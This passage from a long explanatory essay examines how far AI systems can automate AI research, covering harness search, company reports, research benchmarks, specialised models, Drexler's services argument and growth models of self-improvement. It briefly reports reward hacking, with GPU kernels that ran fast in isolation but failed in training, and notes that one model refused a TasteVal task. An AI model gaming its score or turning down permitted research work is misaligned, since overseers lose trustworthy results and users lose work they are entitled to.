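Some results from AIDE² support this. On the selection tasks, Gemini 3 Flash matched or slightly exceeded the more expensive models that the team tried. Every model had the same budget, so a cheaper one could make more attempts, and the result doesn't show that Gemini 3 Flash was equally capable on each attempt. The outer loop used Opus 4.7 throughout, so the experiment also doesn't show whether a cheap model could have invented the rewrites.

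Another experiment compared the original harness with the last one, AIDE₈₅'s, using three models at $20 per run. On ALE-Bench, Gemini 3 Flash scored 1858 with AIDE₈₅'s harness, while Claude Fable 5, a much stronger model, scored 1796 with the original. At a budget of $5, switching Gemini 3 Flash from the original harness to AIDE₈₅'s had raised its score by 254 points. Increasing the budget to $20 and allowing three times as long to run then added only 68.

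Part of that advantage came from fixing a defect in the original harness. In the $20 experiment, 48 of its contest runs stopped early because their prompts had grown too long for the model to read. On MLE-Bench, which is closer to AI research, the new harness helped less, and it made no clear difference to Fable 5, the strongest model tested there. A good harness can therefore make up for a weaker model on some tasks, though a strong model may do well even with a poor one.

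The value of a harness also depends on the model. Zhang, Hu and colleagues ran the harness that the Darwin Gödel Machine had evolved with Claude 3.5 Sonnet on two other models. OpenAI's o3-mini rose from 23.0% on SWE-bench with the simple harness to 33.0% with the evolved one, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet rose from 19.0% to 59.5%. The two models had scored about the same with the simple harness, so the evolved harness revealed an existing difference in ability.

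With strong recent models, the gain from rewriting an agent's code may be mainly lower cost. In *SoL-Pi*, Han (2026) used automated research loops to improve Pi, an existing harness for coding agents. With GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, the new version performed about as well as the old one on 51 tasks, while using 45% to 49% fewer tokens and costing about a third less. Cheaper agents help research because they can run more experiments, but the savings don't make them capable of harder work.

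As with AlphaEvolve, a general-purpose model wrote all the code in these experiments. The results show that the best general model is not always necessary, but they don't show that general competence is unnecessary.

### Fixed weights and a fixed grade

Harness search changes the prompts and code around a model but not the model itself. The next step is to improve the model too, which would bring back the cost of training. *ScienceBuddy* (Yang, 2026) describes a scientific assistant that alternates between improving the harness while the model stays fixed and training the model by reinforcement learning inside the new harness. This training creates new opportunities to change the harness. The evidence so far consists of case studies. Another option is to start with a model trained specially for research.

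The test used to grade self-rewriting agents also limits their progress. The University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis* (2026) explains that these agents slow down or stall once they have learned everything a fixed test can distinguish. The system it reports on tries to avoid this by changing the test as well. According to *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (2026), that system has a reviewer agent that judges the coding agent's work and evolves alongside it. This may keep progress going, but it also makes progress harder to measure, since a higher score might only mean that the reviewer has become more lenient.

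AIDE² avoids that problem by not changing the tasks, budgets and grading rule that people set for it. In their survey of self-improving AI, Chen and colleagues call improvement against a fixed outside test "bounded self-refinement" and distinguish it from open-ended recursive improvement. By that definition, AIDE² is bounded, even though it can rewrite any part of the research agent.

This system automates more of the five research jobs than AlphaEvolve does. Its outer-loop agent examines earlier versions' results to work out what went wrong, so it interprets evidence as well as proposing changes. People still chose the problem and decided what counts as better. Cao and Yang (2026) argue in *Beyond Fixed Representations* that this is a serious restriction, because a new concept's value may become clear only after people have built other things with it, and a test designed beforehand cannot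 reward that value.

Harness search has a small version of this problem. AIDE² builds only on the highest-graded version so far, which means it discards a change that helps only when combined with a later one. The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps weaker agents in its archive, and its best agent on SWE-bench had two ancestors that scored lower than their own parents.

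## General-purpose models as researchers, and whether specialised models can match them

AIDE² and the other self-rewriting agents ran on general-purpose models, which leading AI companies already use for much more than improving harnesses. A specialised system that automated AI research would have to compete with these models.

### Inside Anthropic and Google DeepMind

The most detailed company account is Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026. In the second quarter of that year, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, because Claude wrote most of it. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the real gain, since it counts lines of code and not their value. On the most open-ended programming tasks, Claude's success rate rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76% in May, as judged by another Claude model.

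Claude is strongest when somebody else has set the goal. Anthropic asks every new model to speed up a program that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speedup of about 3x in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52x in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to achieve a 4x speedup.

In a more open-ended project, agents running on Claude investigated whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Anthropic measured success as

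gap recovered = (score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The gap is the difference between how well the weak supervisor does alone and how well the strong model does after training on correct answers. Two human researchers recovered about 23% of it in a week, working perhaps 80 hours combined, while the agents recovered 97% in a combined 800 hours. The agents designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric, and the result did not transfer cleanly to the large models that Anthropic sells.

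Anthropic also tested whether models can choose the next step in an investigation. It collected 129 moments when a researcher had taken an unproductive detour, showed models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. A Claude judge that could see how the session ended preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's 64% of the time, up from 51% for a model released five months earlier. But in 127 other moments when the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. Such a model could therefore help a researcher who is stuck, but would often choose worse next steps than a researcher whose work is going well.

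In September, Anthropic concluded in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 that the model "remains far from substituting for our research scientists and engineers". But the testing organisation METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026).

Google DeepMind has published less. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who leads the development of Gemini, said on the company's podcast that agents control part of its computing power and use it to plan and evaluate experiments for the next Gemini. He added that recursive self-improvement was still some way off (Schock, 2026, *Deepmind*). Yet in a *Financial Times* interview published on 29 November, he called it a major factor in the quality and rapid release of four Gemini 4 models (Faisal, 2026, *DeepMind Says Its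 AI Is Helping Build Itself*).

The two statements are compatible if he used the term in two senses. Faisal describes AI systems that help researchers design architectures, tune settings, generate training data and debug the next model. This is the broad sense, which does not require each gain to make the next one easier.

### TasteVal

These companies were assessing their own products. Oliver Jaffe and Dane Sherburn, at P-Zero Research, built TasteVal as an outside test of one part of research, designing experiments and drawing conclusions from them. It has eight open-ended tasks, on subjects such as selecting training text, fine-tuning language models and protecting a model against hostile prompts. Each attempt works like this:

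1. The model under test describes an experiment in words. It cannot run code itself.
2. A separate coding agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it on one GPU and reports the results.
3. The model reads the report and designs the next experiment.
4. The attempt ends after 40 hours of GPU time or 120 hours overall, and the final submission gets a score on hidden data.

The 24 human experts, some of whom had recently worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, used the same coding agent and had the same budgets. At least two tried each task, and the best attempt became the standard for comparison. Jaffe and Sherburn then calculated

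compute multiplier = GPU hours the expert needs / GPU hours the model needs

where both reach the same score. If a model needs 20 hours to match what the expert achieved in 40, its multiplier is 2.

Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37, so it was probably better than the experts, but the size of its lead is uncertain. It also refused one of the eight tasks. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, including the coding agent and GPU time, while an expert's attempt cost $9,123, mostly in salary.

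The leading models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. The quality of their final results, regardless of how much computing they used, doubled every 14.6 months and did not accelerate. Recent progress has therefore been more in reaching good results sooner than in reaching much better ones.

The tasks are easier than most real research in that the model can check its progress against a clear score. Jaffe and Sherburn removed that score from four tasks and told models only that a hidden measure existed. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though with only four tasks the drop is not statistically significant. The experts had worked with the score available, so 0.54 probably understates how well the model would do against experts who also lacked it.

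Models were also worse than the experts at telling real gains from luck. The best experts began by measuring how much results varied between identical runs, then ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1, another leading model, rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed.

Jaffe and Sherburn had a language model sort 540 submissions by originality. Some only tuned a known method, others combined published parts, and a few changed the structure of one of those parts. None of the 540 contained a structural component new to the literature, nor did any of about 1,600 further experiments from the most successful attempts.

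The experts didn't invent anything either. Of their submissions, 20% tuned a known method, 72% combined published parts and 8% modified a published part. A few days of work on a well-defined problem may not require invention, so TasteVal cannot show whether models are less inventive than people.

### AI4AI-Bench

The scores look much worse on *AI4AI-Bench* (Chi, Li and colleagues, 2026), which tests whether agents can improve training algorithms. It consists of ten existing research projects, each with a working algorithm for a task such as fine-tuning a language model or removing unneeded weights from one. An agent had four hours on one GPU to rewrite each algorithm, with a quick test to guide it. The researchers then ran the agent's code from the start for up to 12 hours and scored the resulting model with an evaluator the agent had no access to.

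A score of 0.1 means the new algorithm is as good as the original, and 1 means a perfect result. Scores in between follow

score = 0.1 + 0.9 × (improvement on the original) / (distance from the original to perfection)

In the weight-removal task, for example, one submission cut the model's perplexity from 53.4 to 16.2. Chi and colleagues measure improvement by the logarithm of perplexity, which fell from 3.98 to 2.79. The best possible perplexity is 1, whose logarithm is 0, so the submission covered 1.19/3.98, or 30%, of the distance and scored about 0.37.

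Six AI systems, run with various amounts of reasoning, averaged 0.166. The best, Claude Opus 5, averaged 0.250. These scores are low partly because of the scale, since a perplexity of 1 would require a model to predict every word with certainty, which is impossible on ordinary text. The benchmark also has no human scores, so these results don't show how the systems compare with human researchers.

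More worryingly, 124 of the 290 attempts scored below 0.1, which means they left the project worse than before.

Of the 263 submissions that changed anything, 141 altered only how training ran, for instance by extending it or adjusting the learning rate, and scored 0.126 on average. The other 122 altered how the model learned, for instance by changing its loss or update rule, and averaged 0.226. As the researchers raised the reasoning setting from lowest to highest, the share of submissions that changed how the model learned rose from 8% to 64%, and the average score rose from 0.094 to 0.196.

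Chi and colleagues conclude that extra reasoning helps mainly by making agents more willing to change how a model learns. But those agents also typically ran 16 evaluations, up from 4, according to 机器之心's *最强AI改进自己仅得0.16分?* (2026), a Chinese article on the benchmark. So the higher scores may come partly from better testing.

The results of AI4AI-Bench and TasteVal are compatible, because Opus 5.5 is newer than any model in AI4AI-Bench, and because TasteVal compares models with people while AI4AI-Bench compares them with perfection. A model can design experiments more efficiently than an expert and still, like the expert, be far from the best possible algorithm.

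### Complete papers, and whether invention is necessary

Few systems have tried to automate the whole research process. The best known is The AI Scientist, Sakana AI's paper-writing program. In 2025, with the organisers' consent, the company submitted three papers written by an improved version to a workshop at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. One received an average score of 6.33 out of 10, enough for acceptance, and the company then withdrew it as planned.

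The accepted paper reported that an idea for making networks generalise better had not worked. Workshops accept a larger share of papers than the main conference, and Sakana AI judged that none of the three met the main conference's standard. People also chose which of the program's papers to submit. The experiment showed that a program could produce a passable minor paper, which is much less demanding than improving the best AI systems.

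On another test, PostTrainBench, people were still well ahead in April 2026. It compares small language models fine-tuned by AI agents with versions tuned by the models' own developers. Jack Clark reports in *Automating AI Research* that the best agents scored 25% to 28%, while the developers' versions scored 51%.

Clark, who also co-wrote Anthropic's essay, doubted in May that AI could invent radical new ideas, but argued that it may not need to. Ideas such as the transformer arrive years apart. In between, researchers mostly make a system larger, find out what breaks, fix it and repeat. Current models are good at much of that work.

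One objection is that the rare ideas and the choice of problems matter most. Earlier sections partly support this, since no architecture search found the transformer, and it was people who thought of sharing weights between candidate networks. Clark accepts that AI systems without such ideas would advance more slowly. His argument therefore makes it plausible that automated progress would continue, but not that it would be as fast as progress by people and machines together.

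### A smaller model trained for the job

If most of the work is routine, a much smaller model with the right training might be able to do it. The clearest test so far is *Frontis-MA1* (2026), from Frontis.AI and Tsinghua University. The model has 35 billion parameters and specialises in machine-learning engineering, the building and improving of programs that train models on a given dataset.

The team assembled 5,758 practice tasks, many of them from Kaggle, and left out competitions that also appear in MLE-Bench. For each task the model learned four operations, which are drafting a program, improving one, debugging one and combining two. It first learned from programs that had scored well, then from the scores of its own new programs through reinforcement learning. Both stages aim to reduce a loss of the form

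L(θ) = −E[w(s) log g(p | τ, a, c; θ)]

Here g is the probability that a model with weights θ writes program p, given task τ, operation a and context c, which contains earlier programs and their results. The weight w(s) depends on the program's measured score s, so training makes the model more likely to write the kinds of program that scored well.

The team tested it on the easier part of MLE-Bench, with 12 hours per task on a consumer graphics card:

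| Model | Harness | Medal rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, before the special training | OpenMLE-Evo | 39.4% |
| Frontis-MA1 | OpenMLE-Evo | 60.6% |
| Frontis-MA1 | OpenMLE-Evo-Max | 71.2% |

The Max version of OpenMLE-Evo, the team's evolutionary harness, adds advice drawn from earlier experience and runs several parts of the search at once. With this version, Frontis-MA1 beat GPT-5.5 and came close to GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, 80 times as many as Frontis-MA1.

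However, GPT-5.5 was running in Codex, a general programming harness. In the team's own tests, OpenMLE-Evo did better than general-purpose harnesses with all four of the leading models they tried. Part of Frontis-MA1's advantage over GPT-5.5 therefore came from the harness, which a general model could use too. Comparing the first two rows of the table isolates the effect of the specialised training, which added 21 percentage points.

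The training also helped outside Kaggle. On NatureBench Lite, which has a different kind of task, Frontis-MA1 matched the best known result on 70% of tasks, compared with 50% for the original model in the same harness.

These gains come close to meeting R1, the first part of Luo and colleagues' test for recursive improvement, because Frontis-MA1's experience of writing training programs made it better at writing them for new tasks. They do not meet R2, the second part, because people designed and ran the model's training, and the model did not use its new skill to revise itself.

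Frontis-MA1 was built from a general language model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B from the Chinese company Alibaba, which could already read instructions, write code and make sense of error messages. The experiment shows that specialised training can make up for a large difference in size, but not that a model could learn machine-learning engineering without first learning from a wide range of text.

### Specialised judgement

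Special training can also help models decide which ideas are worth pursuing, which the search systems in earlier sections left to people. In *Machines acquire scientific taste from institutional traces*, Gong, Li and Zhou (2026) had language models sort pitches for management research into four levels of quality. Eleven leading general models did barely better than chance. Models fine-tuned on journals' past publication decisions did better than both the general models and human experts.

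Here specialised models beat general ones at a research task, but a journal's decision is not the same as an idea's value. A model trained on such decisions learns what editors have accepted, including their habits and fashions. Management research is also very different from AI research, and the specialised models started as broadly trained language models.

The ability to judge proposals is hard to test in AI research, because people often disagree about which ones are best. Anthropic built TASTE, a benchmark separate from TasteVal, from the preferences of experienced AI safety researchers and focused on cases where they agree. Nobody appears to have tried Gong and colleagues' method on this problem. It would need a large record of past decisions about AI research, which would be little help in judging ideas unlike any that came before.

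Google DeepMind built many of the specialised systems described in earlier sections. Schock reports that it is now moving away from separate teams for projects such as AlphaFold, its program for predicting protein shapes, and towards one general approach to science and products. The decision is commercial as well as scientific, since one general model can serve many customers.

### How closely research scores follow general scores

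If research skill depends on general competence, models with higher general scores should also be better researchers. Jaffe and Sherburn compared each leading model's compute multiplier with its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. The multiplier closely tracked the score, and two trend lines, one for models before GPT-5.2 and one for GPT-5.2 onwards, accounted for 95% of the variation in the logarithm of the multiplier.

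The relationship also became steeper after GPT-5.2 was released in December 2025. Before then, the multiplier doubled with every 15.7 points on the index. Since then, it has doubled with every 4.6 points.

This could mean that research skill has begun to improve faster than general ability. Jaffe and Sherburn suggest that it may have improved as a by-product of general progress, without companies training for it directly. If so, direct training could widen the gap. But improvement in the quality of models' final results on TasteVal did not accelerate in the same way, so the change may be limited to how efficiently models use computing.

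The close fit between general scores and research scores is also weaker evidence than it seems that research ability depends on general ability. Both scores have risen over time, and any two abilities that improve over the same period will appear related, even if neither depends on the other. The comparison also covers only general models that were among the best when they came out, so it leaves out any model that might be good at one thing and poor at the rest.

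Frontis-MA1 is that kind of model. Specialised training raised its medal rate on MLE-Bench close to those of much larger general models, so targeted training can raise a model's engineering skill above what its general competence would usually predict. It is unknown how far such training could do the same for other research skills, because MLE-Bench supplies both the problem and the score.

### Uneven abilities

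A general model can be unreliable and still contribute to research. In an early project that Clark describes, mathematicians had a Gemini model try to solve about 700 problems posed by Paul Erdős. They got 13 solutions, one of which they considered interesting. In another project, mathematicians found new proofs with a lot of help from Gemini.

How much a model's unreliability matters depends on the task. If every answer must be right, a model with a 97% chance of being right each time would get five independent answers all right only 86% of the time (0.97⁵). Research needs only one success when a reliable evaluator can check the results. If one in ten of a model's attempts at a proof succeeds, 50 independent attempts have a 99.5% chance (1 − 0.9⁵⁰) of producing at least one valid proof, which a proof checker can identify. A model can therefore produce outstanding research even if it is less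 reliable than a careful person on each attempt.

That advantage disappears when no program can check whether a result is a success. An agent that often picks the right research direction, but cannot tell when it has picked the wrong one, may waste months of computing. This fits the tests above, where models did best with a clear score and worse when the score was hidden or when they had to decide whether a small gain was real.

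A model's abilities also vary by field. Anthropic's system card for Opus 5.5 reports that the model, which beat the experts on TasteVal, still had weaknesses in chemistry and biology that limit how far it can replace scarce experts. AI research rarely requires knowledge of chemistry or biology, so a score averaged across fields would understate the model's ability to do it.

Despite this unevenness, research skill may still depend on breadth, since designing an experiment may draw on mathematics, programming and knowledge of thousands of papers at once. Nobody appears to have published a direct test, which would involve training two models of equal size, one on text of every kind and one only on material about AI, and comparing how well they do research.

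## What the cases share, and the argument that specialised tools are enough

Without such a test, the best evidence comes from comparing existing specialised systems. In this table, "simple baseline" means random search, an older method that does not learn, or a standard hand-designed rule.

| System | What it searched for | Who set the search space | Who wrote the evaluator | Did a simple baseline match it? | Did the gain carry over to large-scale use? | Did the product improve the searcher? |
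|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture search | network designs | people | people | nearly, in later search spaces | for images, yes; for language models, rarely | not tried |
| VeLO | an optimizer's weights | people | people | often | no | no, it failed to train a copy of its own design |
| Random optimizers training one another (2021) | an optimizer's weights | people | people | no | not tested | yes, on familiar tasks |
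| AutoML-Zero | learning algorithms | people | people | no | not tested | no |
| Lion | optimizers | people | people | yes, on language models | partly | no |
| DiscoRL | a reinforcement-learning rule | people | people | only in some small outside tests | on new games, yes; no published test on language models | no |
| AlphaTensor | multiplication methods | people | people | yes, later random searches did | modestly, on the chip it was tuned for | not tried |
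| AlphaDev | sorting programs | people | people | yes, when starting from a human program | yes | no |
| AlphaChip | chip layouts | people | people | disputed | yes, in Google's TPUs | slightly at most |
| AlphaEvolve | programs | people | people | often, for similar systems | yes, in Google's data centers | slightly, by shortening Gemini's training |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | a coding agent's code | people, very broadly | people | no, a fixed rewriter did worse | to other language models, unevenly | apparently, at programming |
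| AIDE² | a research agent's code | people, very broadly | people | not tested | to some outside benchmarks | unclear |

In every case, people wrote the evaluator and set the search space, although the last two systems could change much of an agent's code.

In eight of the twelve cases, a simple baseline came close to the search method in at least some tests. Critics usually treat this as a weakness of the method. It also means that proposing candidates took little intelligence once people had defined a good search space and a score, so a specialised tool could do this. By contrast, random search failed almost completely in AutoML-Zero, where people supplied the least.

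Gains carried over best when the search tested candidates on the real task instead of a small stand-in. AlphaEvolve timed its kernel on the kind of chip that would run it, and AlphaDev could test whole sorting programs. VeLO and Lion were developed on small models, and their advantages shrank or disappeared on large ones. This is a serious obstacle for AI research, because nobody can train a leading language model thousands of times to score candidates.

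The last column has exceptions. The 2021 optimizers sped up their own training without a language model, but only on the kinds of task they had been trained on. The Darwin Gödel Machine got better at rewriting itself, but a general-purpose model wrote the code. General-purpose models also did the little framing that machines have done. One wrote much of a search space for Sergazinov and colleagues, and another, used by AIDE², repaired a broken scoring script.

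### Drexler's argument

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, made the most detailed case that AI can improve AI without a general agent. It has four steps:

1. AI research consists of many technical tasks, such as developing training algorithms, building benchmarks, searching for architectures and designing chips. They are "loosely coupled", and none requires competence at everything.
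2. A bounded service can automate each task. Such a service takes a request, uses limited time and resources to meet it, and stops.
3. Coordinating services is itself a task, so another service can do it.
4. AI systems can therefore keep improving AI technology although no single system does all the work or modifies itself.

On this view, the field as a whole improves. One tool finds a better architecture, engineers use that architecture to build a better tool for writing code, and that tool speeds up the next search. Drexler cites Zoph and Le's line of work on architecture search as a sign that this process had already begun.

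Drexler's later essay, *The Reality of Recursive Improvement*, adds a more modest example. Researchers once worked out by hand how to compute the gradients of each new type of network. Theano, an early software library, automated this mathematics, which let many more people try new networks. Theano had no other competence, so it is good evidence that a narrow tool can speed up AI research, although it did not decide which networks to try.

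Drexler's argument supports the claim that AI research doesn't need a general agent, which is weaker than the claim that it doesn't need general competence. An agent, in his sense, acts in the world in pursuit of goals, while a service can know a great deal without having such goals. His example is a translation system that draws on psychology, history and geophysics but only translates. He could be right about agents even if several of the services need very broad knowledge. He also expects the services to include one that develops new services on demand, and he calls the result a form of general intelligence.

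In the second step, Drexler also assumes that advances in AI will make it possible to automate all human tasks. He then points out that the unautomated parts of AI research are human tasks. It follows that advances in AI will mean those parts can be automated too, but this doesn't show whether specialised or general systems will do the automating.

### Whether the tasks come apart

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, disputed the first step in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019). He argued that many complex tasks do not divide neatly, and gave writing his reply as an example. He had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind, revise it as he wrote and draw on a wide range of background knowledge. He could not see how one service would do the understanding and another the writing. Ngo did not object to AI systems having separate parts, but he doubted that parts whose roles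 were specified by people could compete with parts whose roles emerged in training.

His second objection was that people use most of the same mental faculties for most tasks, and that if many services need the same abilities, it is cheaper to build those abilities once.

In *How Lumpy AI Services?*, the economist Robin Hanson asks how "lumpy" AI services will be. A lump is a set of tasks that one system can do much more efficiently than several. Hanson compares services to firms. A company tends to make a part itself when the part needs close coordination with its other work, and to buy the part when a contract can specify it exactly. Most scholars no longer think unregulated firms would merge into a few giants, as Marx and others expected. Hanson expects large AI systems to keep a lot of internal structure for similar reasons, and largely sides with Drexler.

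One weakness of the comparison with firms, which Drexler also uses, is that specialists such as accountants and chemists also have general competence. They can read each other's memos and notice when a request makes no sense. Firms therefore show that broad work can be divided among specialists, but not that specialists without general competence could do it.

The cases give mixed support to the idea that research tasks are loosely coupled. Google could use both AlphaEvolve's scheduling rule and its faster kernel without adjusting either to suit the other. But AlphaTensor's fastest methods for one chip did poorly on another, and the Darwin Gödel Machine's evolved code helped one language model far more than another. Such tasks can be done separately, but someone then has to make the results work together.

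Ngo's point about resources has held up better than Drexler's picture of many separate services. Even Frontis-MA1 started from a general language model, because teaching it to read instructions and write code from scratch would have been wasteful. Rohin Shah, another AI researcher whom Hanson quotes, expected services to arrive first because they need less computing power, and integrated systems to overtake them later at most tasks. Automated AI research has followed roughly that order. This is evidence about which approach needs fewer resources, but an approach that needs more can still work.

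### Coordination as another service

Drexler proposes a way to match tasks with services. A neural network turns the description of each task and each service into a list of numbers, so that similar ones lie close together. With lists scaled to length 1, the similarity is the sum of the products of matching entries:

similarity = q₁k₁ + q₂k₂ + …

Suppose the vector (0.6, 0.8) represents a task and (0.8, 0.6) represents a service. Their similarity is 0.96. A second service at (1, 0) has a similarity of only 0.6, so the task goes to the first service. If no existing service is similar enough to the task, a development service trains a new system to do it.

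Neural networks can already coordinate specialised parts without general competence. Drexler describes a translation system from 2017 in which a managing component sends sentence fragments to a few of several thousand small "expert" networks. The experts specialised without anyone assigning them subjects. AutoGluon, the AutoML tool, also coordinates many models well without general competence when it combines their predictions.

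In both examples, a quick score for the finished translation or prediction shows whether the parts are working together. Coordinating a research programme means deciding without such a score, before the final result exists, whether a disappointing experiment calls for a larger model, cleaner data or a different question. Ngo argued that combining services for unfamiliar tasks would take a broad understanding of the world. He guessed that Drexler would build the coordinator out of bounded services too. If so, they disagree about whether such a coordinator could compete with a unified one.

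In *The Reality of Recursive Improvement*, Drexler still holds that "nothing hinges on the generality of any tool". But he now singles out language models as "powerful general interfaces" that understand requests, propose solutions, review results and operate other tools. They can therefore do much of the coordinating, and some of the interpreting, that specialised systems had left to people. This revised view fits current practice, in which a language model directs the work in AIDE² and chooses how to use the specialised network in TabFM-Auto. It leaves Drexler's claim about agents unchanged, but it would offer much less support than his earlier argument for the claim that general competence is unnecessary.

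### Why tools might become agents

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the independent writer Gwern Branwen makes a different argument against the conclusion. A tool only gives answers and leaves a person to decide what to do with them, while an agent takes actions itself. Branwen gives two reasons to expect agents to outcompete tools.

One reason to let AI systems act on their own is economic. If people's decisions take up half the time in a process, speeding up everything else can at most double its pace, so the incentive to remove people grows. The other reason is that acting helps a system learn. It can choose which examples to study, how long to think, how large a step to take in training and even how to design its own network. Branwen's evidence includes hyperparameter search, learned optimizers and Zoph and Le's controller, which designs neural networks.

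Branwen also offers a short proof that the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool, because an agent can always choose only to answer. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when acting is useless. This is a substantial assumption because Li and Talwalkar found that random search performed nearly as well as controllers that had learned to choose.

The essay quotes a January 2019 forecast by the AI researcher François Chollet, who suspected that automated search would replace all the deep-learning tricks of the previous few years within a decade. With about two years left, language models still mainly use the transformer, which people designed.

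Drexler answers that a system able to improve AI would first be useful for speeding up ordinary development, where engineers can test each part separately. Building that ability into one self-modifying agent, he argues, would be harder and would add nothing that customers want. He admits, however, that people will probably build general agents anyway unless someone actively prevents it, and that there is no clear boundary between agents and services. *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI*, a sympathetic guide, notes that he says little about when people would want agents. Anthropic thinks that delegating more and more of its research to AI could eventually lead to a single system that designs its own successor, though it does not consider this inevitable.

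Even if Branwen is right, a system can be an agent without being generally competent. Zoph and Le's controller is an agent in his sense, because it makes choices and learns from rewards, but it can only choose the parts of a network. His evidence suggests that a system benefits from controlling more of its own learning, which a narrow system can also do.

### Framing problems and writing evaluators

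Drexler's list of research tasks included building benchmarks and designing chips. He also expected people to keep defining search spaces and tasks "for some time to come", while their role shifted towards describing what they wanted and judging the results. That forecast fits the table's third and fourth columns well, but it leaves open whether this remaining work is one more task to automate or the part of research that needs general competence.

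Cao and Yang make the fullest case that it is different in kind. They describe a "vocabulary gap", the difficulty of inventing new building blocks for solutions, and a "verifier gap", the difficulty of telling which inventions are worth keeping.

A building block π earns its place in the vocabulary if it shortens the solutions to a family of tasks by more than it costs to define:

L(π) + Σ L′(f) < Σ L(f)

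L(π) is the length of the new block's definition, and L(f) and L′(f) are the lengths of the shortest solutions to task f that a search can find within its budget, before and after adding the block. AutoML-Zero's programs, for example, had no loops, so they had to list each repeated step separately. Suppose ten tasks each took 50 instructions, and a loop that took 40 instructions to define cut each to 30. The total, including the loop's definition, would fall from 500 to 340. Cao and Yang also require that the new block let the search solve some tasks it could not solve before.

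Specialised systems can already close a small part of this gap. Cao and Yang mention DreamCoder, a program that solves sets of programming problems. It turns recurring fragments of its solutions into reusable functions and uses the larger library on the next problems. This enlarges the program's own search space, which none of the architecture searches did, but its designers supplied the problems and the test of success.

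The evaluator is harder to automate. Sometimes the right test is clear but slow, as when a drug needs years of trials, and sometimes no existing test can measure a new idea's value. Scott Alexander, in *Book Review* (2019), raised a related problem about tasks with few past examples, such as planning a defence against nuclear attack. People handle these with common sense drawn from thousands of subjects. He reports that Drexler agreed such tasks may need AI that has a broad model of the world and can reason across fields and learn as it works, but maintained that this would still be "a service". Under the definition used here, such a service would have general competence, or come very close.

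AI research may need less breadth than Alexander's example. Part of the work of writing an evaluator can itself be evaluated automatically. For example, the Lion team tested optimizers on small models and hoped the ranking would hold for large ones. A specialised program could compare many small tests and keep those that ranked ten known optimizers in the same order as full-size training runs did. The main obstacle would be the cost of the full-size runs, not a lack of general competence.

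Even then, someone must decide what the full-size models should be good at. Loss on ordinary text is easy to measure but is an imperfect guide to whether a model can do research. Optimizing an imperfect score also leads to reward hacking. In the AIDE² tests, for example, some GPU kernels ran fast in isolation but failed in training. The researchers had to know what the kernels were for to see that speed alone was an inadequate test.

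That knowledge spans much of AI engineering, from chips to training data, but it doesn't include law or medicine. Framing problems in AI research therefore probably takes more breadth than any specialised system in the table has, but less than a general-purpose model has. No one has built a system in between and shown that it can frame these problems. General competence may not be enough either, since a leading general-purpose model seemed to do much worse in TasteVal when no score was visible.

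## How far partial automation can speed up AI progress

If specialised systems take over some research jobs and people keep the rest, the jobs that people keep limit the pace of the whole. A rule from computer engineering, Amdahl's law, gives the size of the limit. Suppose machines do a share f of the work s times as fast as before, and the rest takes as long as it always did. Then

speedup = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

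If a tool speeds up 30% of the work in a 100-day project tenfold, the project takes 70 + 3 = 73 days, a speedup of about 1.4. If it speeds up 90% of the work tenfold, the project takes 10 + 9 = 19 days, a speedup of about 5.3. Even with an infinitely fast tool, the speedups could not exceed 1.43 and 10.

AlphaEvolve's faster kernel illustrates the limit. The original kernel took up only about 5% of Gemini's training time, so even eliminating its running time would have cut training time by only about 5%.

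The formula assumes that every project needs the same mix of work. In practice, people do more of whatever becomes cheap. Kwa (2026), in a note for METR, used this to work out what Anthropic's eightfold increase in code per engineer means for research. If coding was half the job and the mix could not change, code output could at most double, however fast the coding became. An eightfold rise therefore suggests that researchers changed the mix. A standard economic model that allows this is

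researcher output = code^0.5 × other work^0.5

With eight times the code and the same amount of other work, output rises by a factor of √8, or about 2.8. This figure hardly changes when Kwa varies how easily code can replace other work. It falls if AI-written code is wordier or less useful than human code, and Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5.

Research also needs computing power. Kwa cites a rough estimate that a 2.8-fold rise in researcher output speeds up research as a whole by a factor of only about 1.8 (2.8^0.55). Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with the assumptions and the conclusion.

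### One-time and compounding gains

The faster kernel was a one-time gain, whereas a compounding gain makes later gains arrive sooner.

*Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) illustrates the difference with a simple model in which one AI system does all the research and writes one paper a month. After two papers, AI software is twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two such systems. The pace of progress after that depends on how much harder each doubling is than the last.

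| | Papers needed for each doubling | Months each doubling takes |
|---|---|---|
| Three times as many papers each time | 2, 6, 18 | 2, 3, 4.5 |
| One and a half times as many each time | 2, 3, 4.5 | 2, 1.5, 1.1 |

AI improves AI in both rows, but progress slows in the first and speeds up in the second. Progress speeds up only if the number of papers needed grows by less than a factor of two each time the number of AI researchers doubles. Taken literally, the second row reaches infinite efficiency after eight months. That is impossible, so returns would have to fall at some point, but the model does not show when.

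### The growth equation and returns to research

Economists usually describe the same process with an equation from the study of economic growth:

dA/dt = δ E^λ A^(1−β)

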